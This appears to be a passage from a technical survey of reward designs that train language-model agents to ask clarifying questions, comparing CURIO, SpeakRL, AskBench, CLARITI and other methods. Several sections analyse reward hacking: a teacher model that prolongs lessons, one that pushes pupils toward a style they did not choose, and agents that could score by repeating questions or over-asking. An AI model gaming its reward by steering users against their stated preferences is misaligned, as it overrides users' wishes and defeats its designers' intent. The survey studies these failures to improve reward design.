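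The setup uses four language models, and training changes only the teacher. A second model plays the pupil, and a reward model grades the finished lesson. The fourth, the user model, reads the transcript after every turn and gives a probability for each learning style. The curiosity reward is based on these probabilities, not on the teacher's own beliefs about the pupil.

The usual reason for adding the reward is that a single final grade doesn't show which early moves helped. Wan and colleagues add that if most users in the training data share a preference, a model can score well by serving the majority and never learn to ask.

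### Change or level, truth or certainty

Let b(u) be the user model's probability for style u, u* the pupil's true style, and |U| the number of styles. Wan and colleagues score a belief in three ways.

| Score | Formula for φ(b) | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | b(u*) − 1/\|U\| | The probability of the true style |
| Log accuracy | log b(u*) + log \|U\| | The logarithm of that probability |
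| Certainty | Σ over u of b(u) log b(u) + log \|U\| | How far the belief is from even odds, whether or not it is right |

The constants make every score zero when all the styles are equally likely. A designer can reward either the level of a score after each turn, φ(b_{t+1}), or the change in it, γφ(b_{t+1}) − φ(b_t), so the three scores give six possible rewards. Unlike accuracy and log accuracy, certainty can be computed without knowing the pupil's true style.

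Suppose a pupil prefers stories and the user model starts at even odds. The table shows the undiscounted reward for the change in each score, using natural logarithms.

| New belief | Accuracy | Log accuracy | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% stories (correct) | +0.40 | +0.59 | +0.37 |
| 90% hands-on (wrong) | −0.40 | −1.61 | +0.37 |

### Which teachers did better

Wan and colleagues had Gemini, Google's language model, compare each CURIO teacher's lessons with those of a baseline teacher trained only on the final grade. Gemini separately judged how well each lesson suited the pupil's true style and how good the conversation was. A score of 50% means no difference from the baseline. These results are from the paper's July 2025 revision.

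| Reward | Wins on personalisation | Wins on quality |
|---|---|---|
| Change in accuracy | 57.28% | 28.16% |
| Change in log accuracy | 75.95% | 54.43% |
| Level of accuracy | 92.09% | 12.66% |

In the original version, from April, the reward based on the change in accuracy scored much better than in July, with 75.25% on personalisation and 40.25% on quality. The reward based on the change in log accuracy scored 74% and 57.5%, close to its July results. The two rewards were therefore about equal on personalisation in April but far apart in July. In both versions, the log accuracy reward did less damage to the conversation. Its lead over the baseline on quality is small, and the other two rewards in the table made the lessons worse.

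### Why rewarding the level makes lessons longer

Suppose the user model assigns 90% probability to the right style after the pupil's first reply and stays there for the rest of a ten-turn lesson. A reward for the change in accuracy gives 0.4 once. A reward for the level gives 0.4 after every turn, or 4 in total, although the teacher learned nothing after the first reply. Wan and colleagues multiplied the curiosity reward by 9 in the teaching task, so with a reward for the level, each additional turn would add another 3.6.

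The teacher responded by making conversations longer. The incentive resembles that of a question bonus larger than the penalty for asking, except that the teacher can earn the reward without asking anything, by keeping the lesson going and the pupil's style obvious in the transcript. That may be why this teacher often won on personalisation but rarely on quality, since a teacher who refers to stories in every sentence has plainly adapted to the pupil but may not be teaching much about lungs.

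If the agent is rewarded for changes in the score, extra turns earn it no such reward. If γ is below 1, each extra turn gives a small negative reward, because γφ − φ is negative once the score φ has settled above zero.

### Why rewarding certainty makes the teacher push

The certainty reward led to what Wan and colleagues call "controlling behavior". In one case the pupil had said they preferred stories, but the teacher insisted on hands-on activities. Teachers trained this way did very well with one type of pupil and badly with the other.

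The user model's only input is a transcript. If the teacher keeps proposing hands-on activities and the pupil goes along with them, the transcript begins to look like a lesson with a hands-on pupil, so the user model becomes more certain and the teacher gets the reward. Asking an open question and accepting the answer would also make the user model certain, but the teacher can get the reward by pushing every pupil the same way, without listening to any of them.

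The worked figures show why checking the belief against the truth helps. Suppose half the pupils prefer each style, and a teacher makes the user model 90% confident that every pupil is hands-on. Under the certainty reward, the teacher earns 0.37 per pupil. Under the accuracy reward, it gains 0.40 on half the pupils and loses 0.40 on the others, so it earns nothing on average. Under log accuracy, it loses about 0.51 per pupil on average, because the logarithm penalises confident mistakes heavily. The accuracy reward therefore only removes the incentive to push the user model towards unfounded certainty, while log accuracy discourages it. This may partly explain why log accuracy gave better lessons.

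In *deepmind curio*, a blog post about the experiment, Silva points out that the simulated pupil tends to agree with whatever the teacher suggests, so the teacher could probably push it easily. A real child who wanted a story might complain or stop paying attention, and the pushing would then be visible in the transcript.

The baseline teacher settled on a style called "role-playing video", which matched neither type of pupil but received a high grade. The reward model didn't account for the individual pupil's style, so a lesson that mixed styles could score well with any pupil.

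### Did the curiosity reward change the goal?

Wan and colleagues cite Eck and colleagues' theorem on potentials for beliefs to justify rewarding change. Their formula includes the discount factor, but they state no final term, so the theorem's guarantee doesn't cover a lesson of limited length.

If the program used the formula as stated, the intermediate scores cancel and the teacher keeps 9γᴺφ(b_N), where b_N is the user model's belief after the last turn, N. (The starting score is zero at even odds.) Without discounting, ending at 90% gives the teacher 3.6 with the accuracy reward and about 5.3 with log accuracy. The teacher's goal is then to earn a good grade and to leave a transcript that reveals the pupil's style. With the certainty score, the transcript instead has to make the user model sure of something, which the teacher can achieve by steering the pupil.

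The final term would subtract the 3.6 at the end of the lesson, so steering would bring no lasting gain. But the best policy would then be whatever the reward model alone scored highest, possibly the "role-playing video". Invariance would not help, because the final grade left out what the researchers cared about. The improvement in personalisation probably came at least partly from changing the goal, though the curiosity reward may also have helped the teacher learn. A cleaner approach would be to have the reward model grade each lesson against the pupil's real style, then test whether a curiosity reward with the correct final term speeds up learning.

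The weight of 9 also means that the teaching results say nothing about small rewards.

### A task with a right answer

The exercise task is closer to that cleaner approach. The agent is a health adviser that talks to a simulated user for several turns and then recommends an exercise strategy. The correct strategy depends on the user's hidden profile, which includes age, personality and injuries. The agent receives the outcome reward only if it recommends that strategy.

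The April version of the paper illustrated this task with a scripted agent, which couldn't show what a model would learn. For the revised version, Wan and colleagues trained agents. They report that the model recommended the right strategy in 54% of cases before reinforcement learning, 68.5% after training on the outcome reward alone and up to 87.5% with CURIO. They suspect that the baseline memorised links between superficial details and strategies, which failed with new users, while the CURIO agents learned to ask questions that distinguish kinds of user.

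Rewarding the change in accuracy gave the best result, but rewarding the change in certainty also did well here, at about 84%, as Silva notes. The outcome reward probably explains the difference from the teaching task. An adviser that leads the user model to the wrong profile will recommend the wrong strategy and lose that reward. It may also be harder to persuade someone that they don't have a knee injury than that they don't like stories. A certainty reward seems much safer when the final result depends on the truth about the user, which matters because real users' profiles aren't labelled.

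### Smaller rewards, and rewards that only go up

Ozolcer and Bae (2025), in *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users*, tried a much smaller curiosity reward in a simulated health coach. Each user has one of four hidden types, defined by high or low health literacy and high or low confidence in their own abilities. The coach receives a reward of 0.1 or 0.2 times any drop in its uncertainty about the user's type, but only during the first two turns.

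With the larger of these weights, the share of simulated users who reached their goal rose from 93.5% to 97%. But the coach probably didn't do better by understanding its users. Its reported accuracy in identifying their type was 5% without the reward and 4.5% with it, while guessing among four equally common types would give 25%. Ozolcer and Bae compared decision rules and did not train a policy, so the experiment doesn't show what an agent would learn from such a reward. Their pilot with seven real people did not test the curiosity reward.

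Their method rewards a fall in uncertainty but doesn't penalise a rise. *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction* (2026) similarly rewards an increase in belief in the correct answer and ignores a decrease, to avoid penalising an agent for a temporary loss of confidence. But an agent can then collect extra reward by going in circles, as the bicycle did. If the probability of the right answer goes from 50% to 90%, back to 50% and up to 90% again, the agent receives a reward of 0.8 for an overall gain of 0.4. The method also includes an efficiency term, which could offset the extra reward if it is large enough.

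### Two styles and no real pupils

In the teaching task, the pupil has one of two equally likely styles, so the agent has only one bit to learn about the style and can get it with a single direct question. The task therefore doesn't test whether a curiosity reward helps an agent choose among many questions or stop after the useful ones. The pupil's style also never changes, whereas Silva notes that a real person's preferences can depend on mood or the time of day.

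In *Dialogue Model Optimization via Agent Game and Adaptive Tree-based GRPO*, Peng, Tan and colleagues (2026) object to the fixed list of types because preferences in open conversation are often vague or continuous. They train a simulated user on conversations between real players and characters in an online game. Before each reply, this user outputs a signal to continue or leave. The agent's immediate reward is 1 minus an adjusted probability of leaving, and the adjustment makes the user less patient as training goes on.

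This reward doesn't require labels for types of user, but it trains the agent to hold the user's interest rather than to understand them. That suits a game character whose makers want long conversations. In a restaurant booking assistant, it would encourage the agent to prolong conversations that users would rather finish.

Wan and colleagues used models for the pupil, the grader and the final judge, so nobody knows whether children would have learned more from the CURIO teacher. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (Naous, Boutilier and colleagues, 2026) makes some progress on the simulated user. Its simulators, trained on records of real people talking to assistants, produce private thoughts and a rating of the assistant along with each reply. Assistants trained on these ratings did as well as those trained with a separate judge, with less than half the computation.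 The ratings might reflect a teacher's pushiness even when the simulated user's replies are polite, but they are still a model's estimate of what a person would feel.

### Curiosity and privacy

A curiosity reward gives an agent a reason to collect personal information. CURIO's formulas don't penalize intrusive questions, so the health adviser gets the same reward for learning about an injury as for learning something harmless that changes the user model's belief by the same amount. A reward for the change in certainty at least stops once the user model is sure, but an agent with many traits to discover could keep collecting information for a long time.

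*Learning What to Ask for Tomorrow* (2026) describes an agent that carries out tasks on the web and asks about preferences that might be useful later. While booking a hotel, for example, it might ask which seat the user prefers on a future flight. The agent weighs the expected benefit of a question against the burden of asking it and the privacy risk of disclosure.

Removing the penalty for asking made the agent ask 1.79 times as many questions. The agent did slightly better on its tasks, but the net benefit fell once the researchers subtracted a penalty for the questions. Removing the privacy term raised the measured risk from disclosures from 0.058 to 0.092, while the benefit to the tasks changed by only 0.007. Without that term, the agent collected more sensitive information for almost no practical gain, and a reward for learning about the user would encourage the same kind of question.

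Penalizing an agent for the disclosures it elicits doesn't show users what it has concluded about them. In *Learning to summarize user information for personalized reinforcement learning from human feedback*, Nam, Wan and colleagues (2025) train a model to summarize a user's preferences in ordinary text. A person can read this summary and object to it, whereas a pupil wrongly marked as hands-on by the user model had no way to do so.

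## Can the question itself be graded?

A designer can also grade the question directly, using a program to check its form and a language model to judge its content. The agent then earns reward for a good question even if it later fails at the task, such as making a booking. The accuracy of the grade depends on how well the grader understands what the agent needs to know.

### Marks from a judge

In *SpeakRL*, Acikgoz, Oh and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to clarify requests for hotels, restaurants, trains and taxis. The model earns up to 1 for form if it puts its private reasoning and its question inside the correct markers and in the right order. Claude Sonnet 4 reads the conversation and the question to grade the content. It gives another 1 if the question is relevant, clear and specific, follows from what came before and moves the task forward, and 0 if the question is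 poor or missing. The model gets no reward for completing the task.

Under this reward, an agent never gains by staying silent. Suppose seven of the eight rollouts in a GRPO group ask questions that the judge likes, and the eighth correctly asks nothing because the user has already said everything it needs. The eighth gets an advantage of −2.65, and the others get +0.38 each. The training data made this less of a problem, because Claude had written all 25,000 conversations around ambiguities and the researchers kept only those that succeeded through clarification.

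They tested the model on tasks from MultiWOZ 2.4, a collection of booking dialogues, with Claude as the simulated user.

| Method | Success | Average turns |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, prompted | 25.63% | 8.12 |
| Trained to imitate good conversations | 28.78% | 7.32 |
| Trained on preference pairs (DPO) | 45.73% | 5.92 |
| SpeakRL | 46.17% | 5.82 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, prompted | 44.08% | 6.28 |

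Success nearly doubled although the reward did not include it. However, direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse examples, did almost as well without grading any questions. Here, the better example was a conversation that succeeded after clarification, and the worse one had the same goal but left out the questions and failed. SpeakRL's lead of 0.44 points is much smaller than the 3.23-point standard deviation of DPO's score over five test runs. The experiment therefore gives good evidence for teaching the model what happens when it doesn't ask, but little evidence for using a judge to teach this.

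Claude also wrote the data, graded the questions and answered them, so a question that suits Claude may work less well with people. The test goals came from the same part of MultiWOZ as the training goals.

Acikgoz and colleagues acknowledge that the reward does not penalise unnecessary questions, and warn that in other settings this could lead to long or repetitive ones. Their own results show mild signs of this. Questions started at around 10 tokens and grew steadily during training, which they interpret as the model learning to ask fuller questions. Late in training, the model's private reasoning included plans to confirm the user's travel arrangements just to avoid mix-ups. But conversations became 28% shorter overall, so any extra checking took less time than the clarification saved.

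### A list of missing facts

A judge can be more exact if it is given the details the user left out. *When and What to Ask* (Zhao, Fang and Cheng, 2026) introduced AskBench, which turns ordinary exam questions into conversations. A language model removes or blurs important details in a question and lists what it removed in a rubric, which has 3.7 items on average. A medical question, for example, might lose the patient's age and history. In a second version, the question keeps all its details but gains false claims, and the rubric lists the claims that the agent has to correct.

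The same method produces training data. After each of the agent's turns, a judge (Qwen3-30B) marks which items the agent has just asked about, and the program assigns a reward.

| What the agent does | Before the last turn | On the last turn |
|---|---|---|
| Gives an answer | −2.0 | +1.0 if correct, −1.0 if wrong |
| Asks about nothing on the list | −0.8 | −2.0 |
| Asks about some of the items | +0.8 | −2.0 |
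| Asks about every item | +1.0 | −2.0 |

The designers gave a complete question a higher reward to encourage the agent to ask about everything at once. Over a whole conversation, though, that reward may not be enough. Suppose a booking request leaves out the restaurant and the time. Asking for both together earns 1.0, while asking for them separately earns 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6. A correct answer at the end brings the totals to 2.0 and 2.6. With four missing items and enough turns to ask about each separately, the totals are 2.0 and 4.2.

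This assumes the agent can answer as soon as it knows enough. Taken literally, the formula subtracts 2.0 for any answer before the last turn. If the last turn is always the third, an agent that asks for both facts and then answers correctly on turn two gets 1.0 − 2.0 = −1.0. It would score higher by asking for both facts again on turn two, because the judge marks what the latest message asks about, even if the user has already replied. That earns 1.0 + 1.0 + 1.0 = 3.0, which is also more than it would get by asking for them separately.

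The test protocol limits both tricks. A conversation has at most three turns and the last must be an answer, so the agent can ask only twice. It can't work through a typical list one item at a time, though it could still split the list in two. Zhao and colleagues don't give the turn limit for training or say whether the program adds up rewards across turns. They say the rewards lie between −2 and 1, which would fit a program that scores each turn separately. In that case, a complete question scores higher than a partial one, as intended.

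The trained agents asked more useful questions. In the table, coverage is the share of conversations in which the agent resolved every item before answering. The last column is the share in which it asked another question after resolving every item.

| Model, tested on questions with missing facts | Correct answers | Coverage | Redundant questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 33.2% | 21.4% | 0.3% |
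| The same, trained by imitation | 42.5% | 57.9% | 11.1% |
| The same, trained with the rubric reward | 61.5% | 67.9% | 3.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, untrained for this | 56.7% | 12.4% | 0.0% |

Some of the gain in correct answers probably comes from better answering, because training also raised the model's score on complete questions, which need no clarification. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, that score rose from 65.3% to 93.6%. The mathematics problems give clearer evidence that asking helped. Accuracy on complete questions barely changed (76% to 78%), but accuracy on questions with missing facts rose from 42% to 73% as coverage rose from 34% to 83%.

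More coverage doesn't always mean more correct answers. Zhao and colleagues trained a second agent to correct false claims. On questions containing such claims, it resolved every item in 89.4% of conversations but answered only 54.8% of the questions correctly. The agent trained on missing facts resolved every item in only 64.1% of conversations but answered 62.8% of the questions correctly. The second agent also asked redundant questions in 46.3% of these conversations. This would be expected if training rewarded repetition, but the experiment doesn't establish the cause.

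Both agents also became less likely to answer clear requests directly. On IN3, a set of vague and clear tasks for assistants, the original model always responded directly to the clear ones. The agent trained on missing facts did so 62.5% of the time and the other agent 50%. These figures are rough, since the published rates are consistent with a test of only eight clear tasks. The drop isn't surprising, because every training question had something wrong with it, so the agents never practised on clear requests.

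The rubrics have errors too. Zhao and colleagues checked 50 rubrics from the missing-facts version and found that 45 were complete. If a rubric omits an item, a sensible question about it can lose 0.8 for being off target. *RubricArmor* (2026) describes the opposite error in rubrics for ordinary answers, where a response can ignore a requirement that the rubric omits and still get full marks.

Judges also disagree about the grades for questions. When three models re-scored 50 conversations, each pair agreed 96–98% of the time on whether the final answer was correct, but only 60–80% of the time on the grades for earlier turns. The reward for asking questions is therefore much noisier than the reward for a correct answer. The researchers also didn't test other reward values, so it is unclear how much the results depend on using 0.8 rather than, say, 0.3.

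### Finding out which questions matter

If a rubric counts every missing fact equally, an agent earns the same reward for asking about a trivial fact as for asking about one that decides the outcome. In *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) first measured which facts make a difference. They studied software issues, which are reports where users describe a bug or ask for a change. They identified six kinds of missing information in 112 vague reports, including error messages, steps to reproduce the problem, and the behaviour the user expected.

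They then removed different combinations of these from complete reports and had a coding agent attempt 700 of the results. Its success rate was 23.7%, compared with 43.8% with the complete reports. To divide up the blame, they fitted statistical models that predict success from the kinds of information present, and calculated a Shapley value for each kind. This measures how much a factor changes the prediction, averaged over its combinations with the other factors. Scaled to add up to 1, the results were:

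| Information | Weight |
|---|---|
| Error information | 0.340 |
| How to implement the change | 0.184 |
| Version and environment | 0.163 |
| Steps to reproduce | 0.143 |
| Expected behaviour | 0.105 |
| External references | 0.065 |

The order is only a rough guide because the confidence intervals overlap, as Vijayvargiya and colleagues say. They also averaged the absolute size of each effect, so a kind of information could get a high weight by making failure more likely, though that seems improbable for an error message.

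A question about something important is still useless if the user can't answer it. The researchers counted a question as answerable if the complete report contained the answer and the shortened one didn't. Answerable questions tended to be about things a user can see or copy, such as a stack trace (the list of function calls that led to a crash) or the Python version. Unanswerable ones were about internal workings or matters of opinion, such as which version would be best. When models asked more questions, a smaller share was answerable and the coding agent's success levelled off.

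Vijayvargiya and colleagues used these findings to train CLARITI, a model with 8 billion parameters that writes one set of questions before the coding agent starts work. Rewarding it for the coding agent's success would have meant running that agent for up to 30 steps for every set of questions. Instead, a judge (Qwen3-32B) gives each set four scores:

1. Non-redundancy is the share of questions that the shortened report doesn't already answer.
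2. Diversity is the share that don't resemble other questions in the set or in recent sets for other issues.
3. Answerability is the share that the complete report answers.
4. Relevance is the average weight of the information that the questions request.

The reward is the average of the four scores. A set that scores below 0.5 on either of the first two gets zero for the scores that follow.

The coding agent solved 22.4% of 250 test issues with no questions, 35.6% with GPT-5's questions, 36.8% with CLARITI's, and 41.6% with the complete reports. CLARITI and GPT-5 differ by only three issues, so they did about equally well, but CLARITI asked 41% fewer questions on average (3.0 versus 5.1). Questions about error information made up 26.4% of CLARITI's total and 10.2% of GPT-5's.

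The way the reward is calculated probably helps explain the shorter lists. All four scores are averages or shares, so an extra question doesn't raise the total by itself, and one that is worse than the rest lowers it. This removes the incentive to ask more questions, which a fixed bonus for each question creates.

It can also discourage a useful question. Suppose a report lacks both the error message and the expected behaviour. A set that asks only for the error message gets a relevance score of 0.340, while a set that asks for both gets (0.340 + 0.105) / 2 = 0.2225. If the other scores are perfect either way, CLARITI earns more by leaving out the second question, even if the coding agent needs the answer. (An appendix lists different weights, but error information is still at the top and the same problem arises.)

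*HiL Bench*, a test of when agents ask for help, avoids this by also counting what the agent failed to ask about. Its score, Ask-F1, combines precision (the share of questions that are on target) with recall (the share of obstacles the questions uncover). If a task has two obstacles, asking one good question gives a precision of 1 but a recall of 0.5, for a score of 0.67. Asking two good questions gives a score of 1, and adding two useless ones lowers it to 0.67. Training with a reward based on this score improved both precision and recall in a 32-billion-parameter model.

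### Are four scores harder to cheat than one?

Vijayvargiya and colleagues expect each of the four parts of CLARITI's reward to help keep the agent from gaming the others. An agent could easily get a perfect answerability score by asking for something the report already states, such as the exit code. The redundancy check comes first to prevent this. The agent might then settle on a stock question that most users can answer, such as a request for software versions. The diversity check catches this because the same question recurs across issues. The remaining questions could still be answerable but unimportant, and the relevance weights are meant to address that. Because all four scores count equally, raising one at the expense of the others brings little benefit.

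The argument is sensible, but the researchers tested only part of it. They trained versions without the answerability score and without the relevance score, but never removed the redundancy check or the diversity check, which are supposed to stop the simplest tricks. Most sets failed the redundancy check early in training, but that doesn't show what the agent would have learned without it.

There is better evidence that CLARITI didn't just learn to get high scores from its judge. The test issues came from different software projects, a different model (GPT-5) judged the test questions, and success depended on whether the repaired code passed its tests. Before reinforcement learning, CLARITI's model raised the coding agent's success rate to only 24.2%, so most of the improvement came from training on the reward.

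The results of removing a score are harder to interpret. Removing the relevance score lowered success from 36.8% to 32.0%, and removing the answerability score lowered it to 24.4%. Vijayvargiya and colleagues conclude that unanswerable questions lower success by cluttering what the coding agent reads. But both reduced versions asked about 0.85 answerable questions per issue (the number of questions times the answerable share), and GPT-5 asked more unanswerable questions than either and did much better. The answerability score evidently matters, but perhaps not because it reduces clutter.

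### A robot with a list of good questions

All three methods need a judge during training. Ramrakhya, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Grounding Multimodal LLMs to Embodied Agents that Ask for Help*, had a language model do the grading in advance. Their agent is a robot in a simulated home. A user asks it to bring "the cup", and the robot has to find all the cups, work out which one the user means and put it in the right place. It can ask only yes-or-no questions about an object's appearance, size or location.

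Before training, the researchers gave Llama 3 a written description of each home and the object the user wanted. It listed the steps of the task and every efficient sequence of questions. The reward at each step is then

10 for completing the task + 2.5 for completing a step on the list + a share of 1 for a useful question − 0.05 for a question over budget − 0.01

The budget is normally the smallest number of questions that can identify the object. If that number is three, each useful question earns 0.33 until the robot has asked three, and later ones earn nothing, so the robot can't earn more than 1 for questions, however many it asks.

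The robot completed 89.8% of tasks in unfamiliar homes and 65.2% when the kind of task was also new, which usually meant more objects to tell apart. A robot rewarded only for completing tasks never completed one. A third robot, rewarded for steps that involved the right object but not for questions, completed 34.9% and 16.5% respectively, about the same as if it had picked an object at random. In the unfamiliar homes, it asked 3.8 times as many questions as it needed and evidently learned little from the answers.

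This comparison overstates the case for rewarding questions. The full reward also covered searching the home for all the candidates, which the third robot's reward did not, so part of the improvement could come from better searching.

The successful robot also asked too many questions, about 2.5 times the minimum, possibly because the penalty was so small. Each extra question reduces the reward by 0.06, including 0.01 for taking a step, while completing the task adds 10. Even ignoring the reward for intermediate steps, a question is worth asking if it raises the chance of success by more than 0.6 percentage points. The researchers used PPO without normalising the advantages, so the penalty stayed small. When they allowed up to four extra questions without a penalty, both the success rate and the number of questions rose further.

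### What the designer has to supply

The four rewards need different kinds of preparation.

| Method | Before training | During training | Discouragement of needless questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpeakRL | Conversations containing ambiguities | A judge for each question | None |
| AskBench | Complete questions, correct answers and lists of what is missing | A judge for each turn | −0.8 if off target, but not if repeated |
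| CLARITI | Complete issue reports and 700 trial runs | Six judge prompts for each set of questions | Lower scores for redundant or unanswerable questions |
| The robot | Full details of each home and lists of good questions | No judge | −0.05 for each question over budget |

CLARITI's measurements are the hardest to transfer. Someone building a medical assistant can't reuse the weight for error messages, and would have to identify the kinds of missing information and run the trials again. The robot's lists are easy to use once written, but they depend on a small, fixed set of questions. If the robot could word its questions freely, a program couldn't simply look up whether a question was on the list.

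Three of the methods also depend on knowing what the user left out, which designers rarely know about real users. A judge like SpeakRL's needs only the conversation, so it could grade questions to real people. The same approach can extend to refusals. When a model declines to answer, *Abstain-R1* (Zhai, Liang and Kang) rewards it for correctly naming what is missing. But a judge that doesn't know what the user wants can't tell whether the answer to a question will matter. It could give full marks to a clear, polite and relevant question about airlines when both flights are on the same airline.

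## How can an agent learn when not to ask?

Most of the rewards described so far for good questions give an agent little reason to stay silent. It can learn restraint only if a needless question lowers its reward, or at least doesn't raise it.

### A teacher with limited patience

Li, Miller and colleagues (2016), in *Learning through Dialogue Interactions by Asking Questions*, trained a simple program, the student, to answer a simulated teacher's questions about films. The student could ask one question before answering. Its reward was 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, minus a penalty if it asked. The penalty ranged from 0 to 2 and represented the teacher's patience. Because a right answer was worth 2 more than a wrong one, asking raised the expected reward when the penalty was less than twice the increase in the chance of being right. On the restaurant example's scale, the penalty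 c ranged from 0 to 1.

One network decided whether to ask, and others gave the final answer. Training worked better when the researchers trained the answering networks first and added the decision to ask later, probably because a question can't raise the reward until the agent can use the reply.

Li and colleagues report results for two tasks. In one, the teacher's question might contain misspelled words, and the student could check what it meant. In the other, the student's database might lack the answer, and the student could ask the teacher for it before the teacher repeated the question. A "poor" student always had the task's problem, a "medium" student had it half the time and a "good" student never had it.

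The good student didn't ask about spelling. The poor student always asked when the penalty for asking was low, then asked less as the penalty rose. Good students stopped asking at a lower penalty than the others. When the poor and medium students asked less, their accuracy fell.

In a separate experiment, where students learned from example dialogues, asking raised accuracy from under 1% to 88.5% when the answer was missing, but only from 74.2% to 80.7% when words were misspelled. At those accuracies, a student should stop asking once the penalty per question reaches about 1.75 in the first case and 0.13 in the second. The same penalty can therefore produce very different behaviour in different tasks, as it should. But each student learned with one fixed penalty, so adapting to a more patient teacher would require training a new student.

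### Telling the agent the price

Berant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*, avoid this by including the costs in the prompt. Their reward is

Reward = accuracy − α × number of questions − β × number of words in the final answer

Accuracy measures word overlap with the correct answer, from 0 to 100. Suppose someone asks how many national basketball championships Louisville has won, without saying whether they mean the men's or the women's team. The assistant should ask which team they mean if the penalty for questions (α) is low, give both numbers if the penalty for words (β) is low, and guess if both penalties are high.

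The same model, Gemma 2 9B, plays the assistant and the user, though only the assistant learns. The user knows which meaning is intended but starts with the ambiguous question. For each question, the program generates 192 conversations, picking α at random from 0, 2 and 20, and β from 0.1, 0.7 and 5. The assistant can ask at most once and then give one answer or several, which makes four possible strategies. For each pair of α and β values, the program finds the strategy with the highest average reward across the possible meanings. It then trains the assistant to imitate the best conversations that used that strategy, and repeats the process three times.

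The averaging matters because a lucky guess can earn more than a sensible question, as it did with the Italian request. However, the program discards conversations with very low accuracy before it calculates the average. This removes many wrong guesses, so it could make guessing look better than it is.

The table shows results on PACIFIC, a set of questions about financial reports, averaged over all the cost settings. The "hindsight" row shows what the trained model would have earned if it had used the best strategy for each question.

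| Method | Reward, ambiguous | Reward, clear | Asked, ambiguous | Asked, clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted with the costs and told to reason | 33.0 | 52.1 | 16.5% | 4.9% |
| Always answers directly | 42.4 | 56.9 | 0% | 0% |
| Always asks | 45.5 | 46.9 | 100% | 100% |
| Trained by self-play | 54.3 | 65.7 | 42.9% | 20.6% |
| Trained, best strategy in hindsight | 65.2 | 71.0 | 43.5% | 15.6% |

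The trained model asked about as often as it should have on ambiguous questions and slightly too often on clear ones. Part of its higher reward came from better answers, since it also beat direct answering on clear questions, where asking has little value.

On AmbigQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, the untrained model asked more when the prompt gave a higher penalty for asking. Telling it to reason first stopped this, but its behaviour then hardly changed with the penalty. After training, the model asked less as α rose and listed fewer alternatives as β rose. At new penalties between the training values, it asked at a rate between those for the neighbouring penalties. One model can therefore serve both patient and impatient users, as long as it is told which kind it has.

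### Penalising questions about clear requests

*When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* presents CIGAsk, a method that adds two rewards. One teaches the model what to ask, and the other uses the labels for ambiguous requests to teach it when to ask.

The first is an information reward for each clarifying question. A frozen copy of the model calculates the probability of the correct answer twice, once with the user's reply in the transcript and once without it:

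Information gain = log P(correct answer | transcript with reply) − log P(correct answer | transcript without reply)

The program limits this to between −0.5 and 2 nats and multiplies it by 0.3. IGPO and InfoPO calculate such probabilities with the model being trained. When Li, Wu and Meng tried that, the model asked questions about only 23.3% of ambiguous requests, compared with 87.3% when they used the frozen copy.

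The information reward does little to directly encourage the agent to ask more often. The program subtracts the average gain of the questions in the group from each question's gain, so questions above the average become more likely and those below it less likely. A rollout without a question gets no information reward.

The second reward, which the program adds at the end of the conversation, deals with whether to ask at all:

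| | Asked at least once | Never asked |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous request | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| Clear request | −0.3 | 0 |

Li, Wu and Meng give a bonus of 0.3 for asking when a request is ambiguous, and a penalty of 0.3 for asking when it is clear or not asking when it is ambiguous. Answering a clear request directly earns no bonus. Suppose the model estimates that a request is ambiguous with probability p. From this reward alone, asking earns 0.3p − 0.3(1 − p) on average and not asking earns −0.3p, so asking is better when p is above 1/3. If answering a clear request directly also earned 0.3, asking would be better only when p was above 1/2. Withholding that bonus makes the model more likely to ask when it is unsure.

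This helps a model that starts out never asking, but also makes over-asking more likely. The table shows each reward's effect on PACIFIC, with answer scores from 0 to 1.

| Rewards | Answer score | Asked, ambiguous | Asked, clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 0.683 | 8.7% | 3.5% |
| Outcome and information | 0.736 | 17.1% | 3.6% |
| Outcome and end bonus | 0.744 | 76.3% | 16.7% |
| All three | 0.795 | 87.3% | 26.0% |

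Only about 16% of PACIFIC requests are ambiguous. At that rate, about 61% of the conversations in which the full model asked a question began with a clear request. Its better answers could still justify the extra questions. If it asked only one question in each conversation where it asked any, it would beat the outcome-only model as long as each question reduced the value to the user by less than about 0.36, where a perfect answer is worth 1.

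The same training made other models more selective. Gemma-2-9B asked questions about 81.3% of ambiguous requests and 3.1% of clear ones, and Zephyr-7B asked about 71.2% and 4.4%. Li, Wu and Meng present the Gemma result as better than the 42.9% and 20.6% that Berant and colleagues report for the same model, but the latter figures are averages over several penalties for asking, including a high one at which the model was often right not to ask.

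The size of the end bonus also matters, though it is hard to say how much. The answer score was 0.702 with a bonus of 0.1 and 0.703 with a bonus of 0.5, both lower than the 0.736 without an end bonus. Each setting had only one training run, so some of the advantage of the 0.3 bonus may be luck.

The Qwen model trained with all three rewards didn't ask indiscriminately outside PACIFIC. It asked for clarification on 5.6% of the general-knowledge questions in TriviaQA and 9.4% of those in NQ Open. Some of its requests were sensible, such as asking which year someone meant by "this month".

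### Charging for wasted turns

Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*, penalise time spent instead of labelling requests as clear or ambiguous. They collected 4,930 detailed requests from users of a commercial assistant and made vague versions of them. For example, a request to summarise an article in five bullet points about its economic implications became "Help me work on this article".

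Their training method, DialogGRPO, uses conversations prepared in advance. At each point, a separate model that knows the missing details proposes several questions, and a simulated user replies to each. A question that brings out new information earns

Reward = w × min(new facts, cap) + average over later paths of (final answer score − λ × further turns)

where w is a fixed weight and λ is the charge per turn. The first part rewards new facts up to a limit, and the second estimates how well the conversation will go from there. A question that brings nothing new earns the average second part for that point in the conversation, minus λ. This treats the agent as being where it was before, but with one turn wasted.

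The table shows how often the resulting model asked a question when it received a request.

| Model | Purpose unclear | Purpose and details unclear | Complete request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 1.6% | 2.0% | 1.6% |
| Prompted to ask when necessary | 38.4% | 47.2% | 42.8% |
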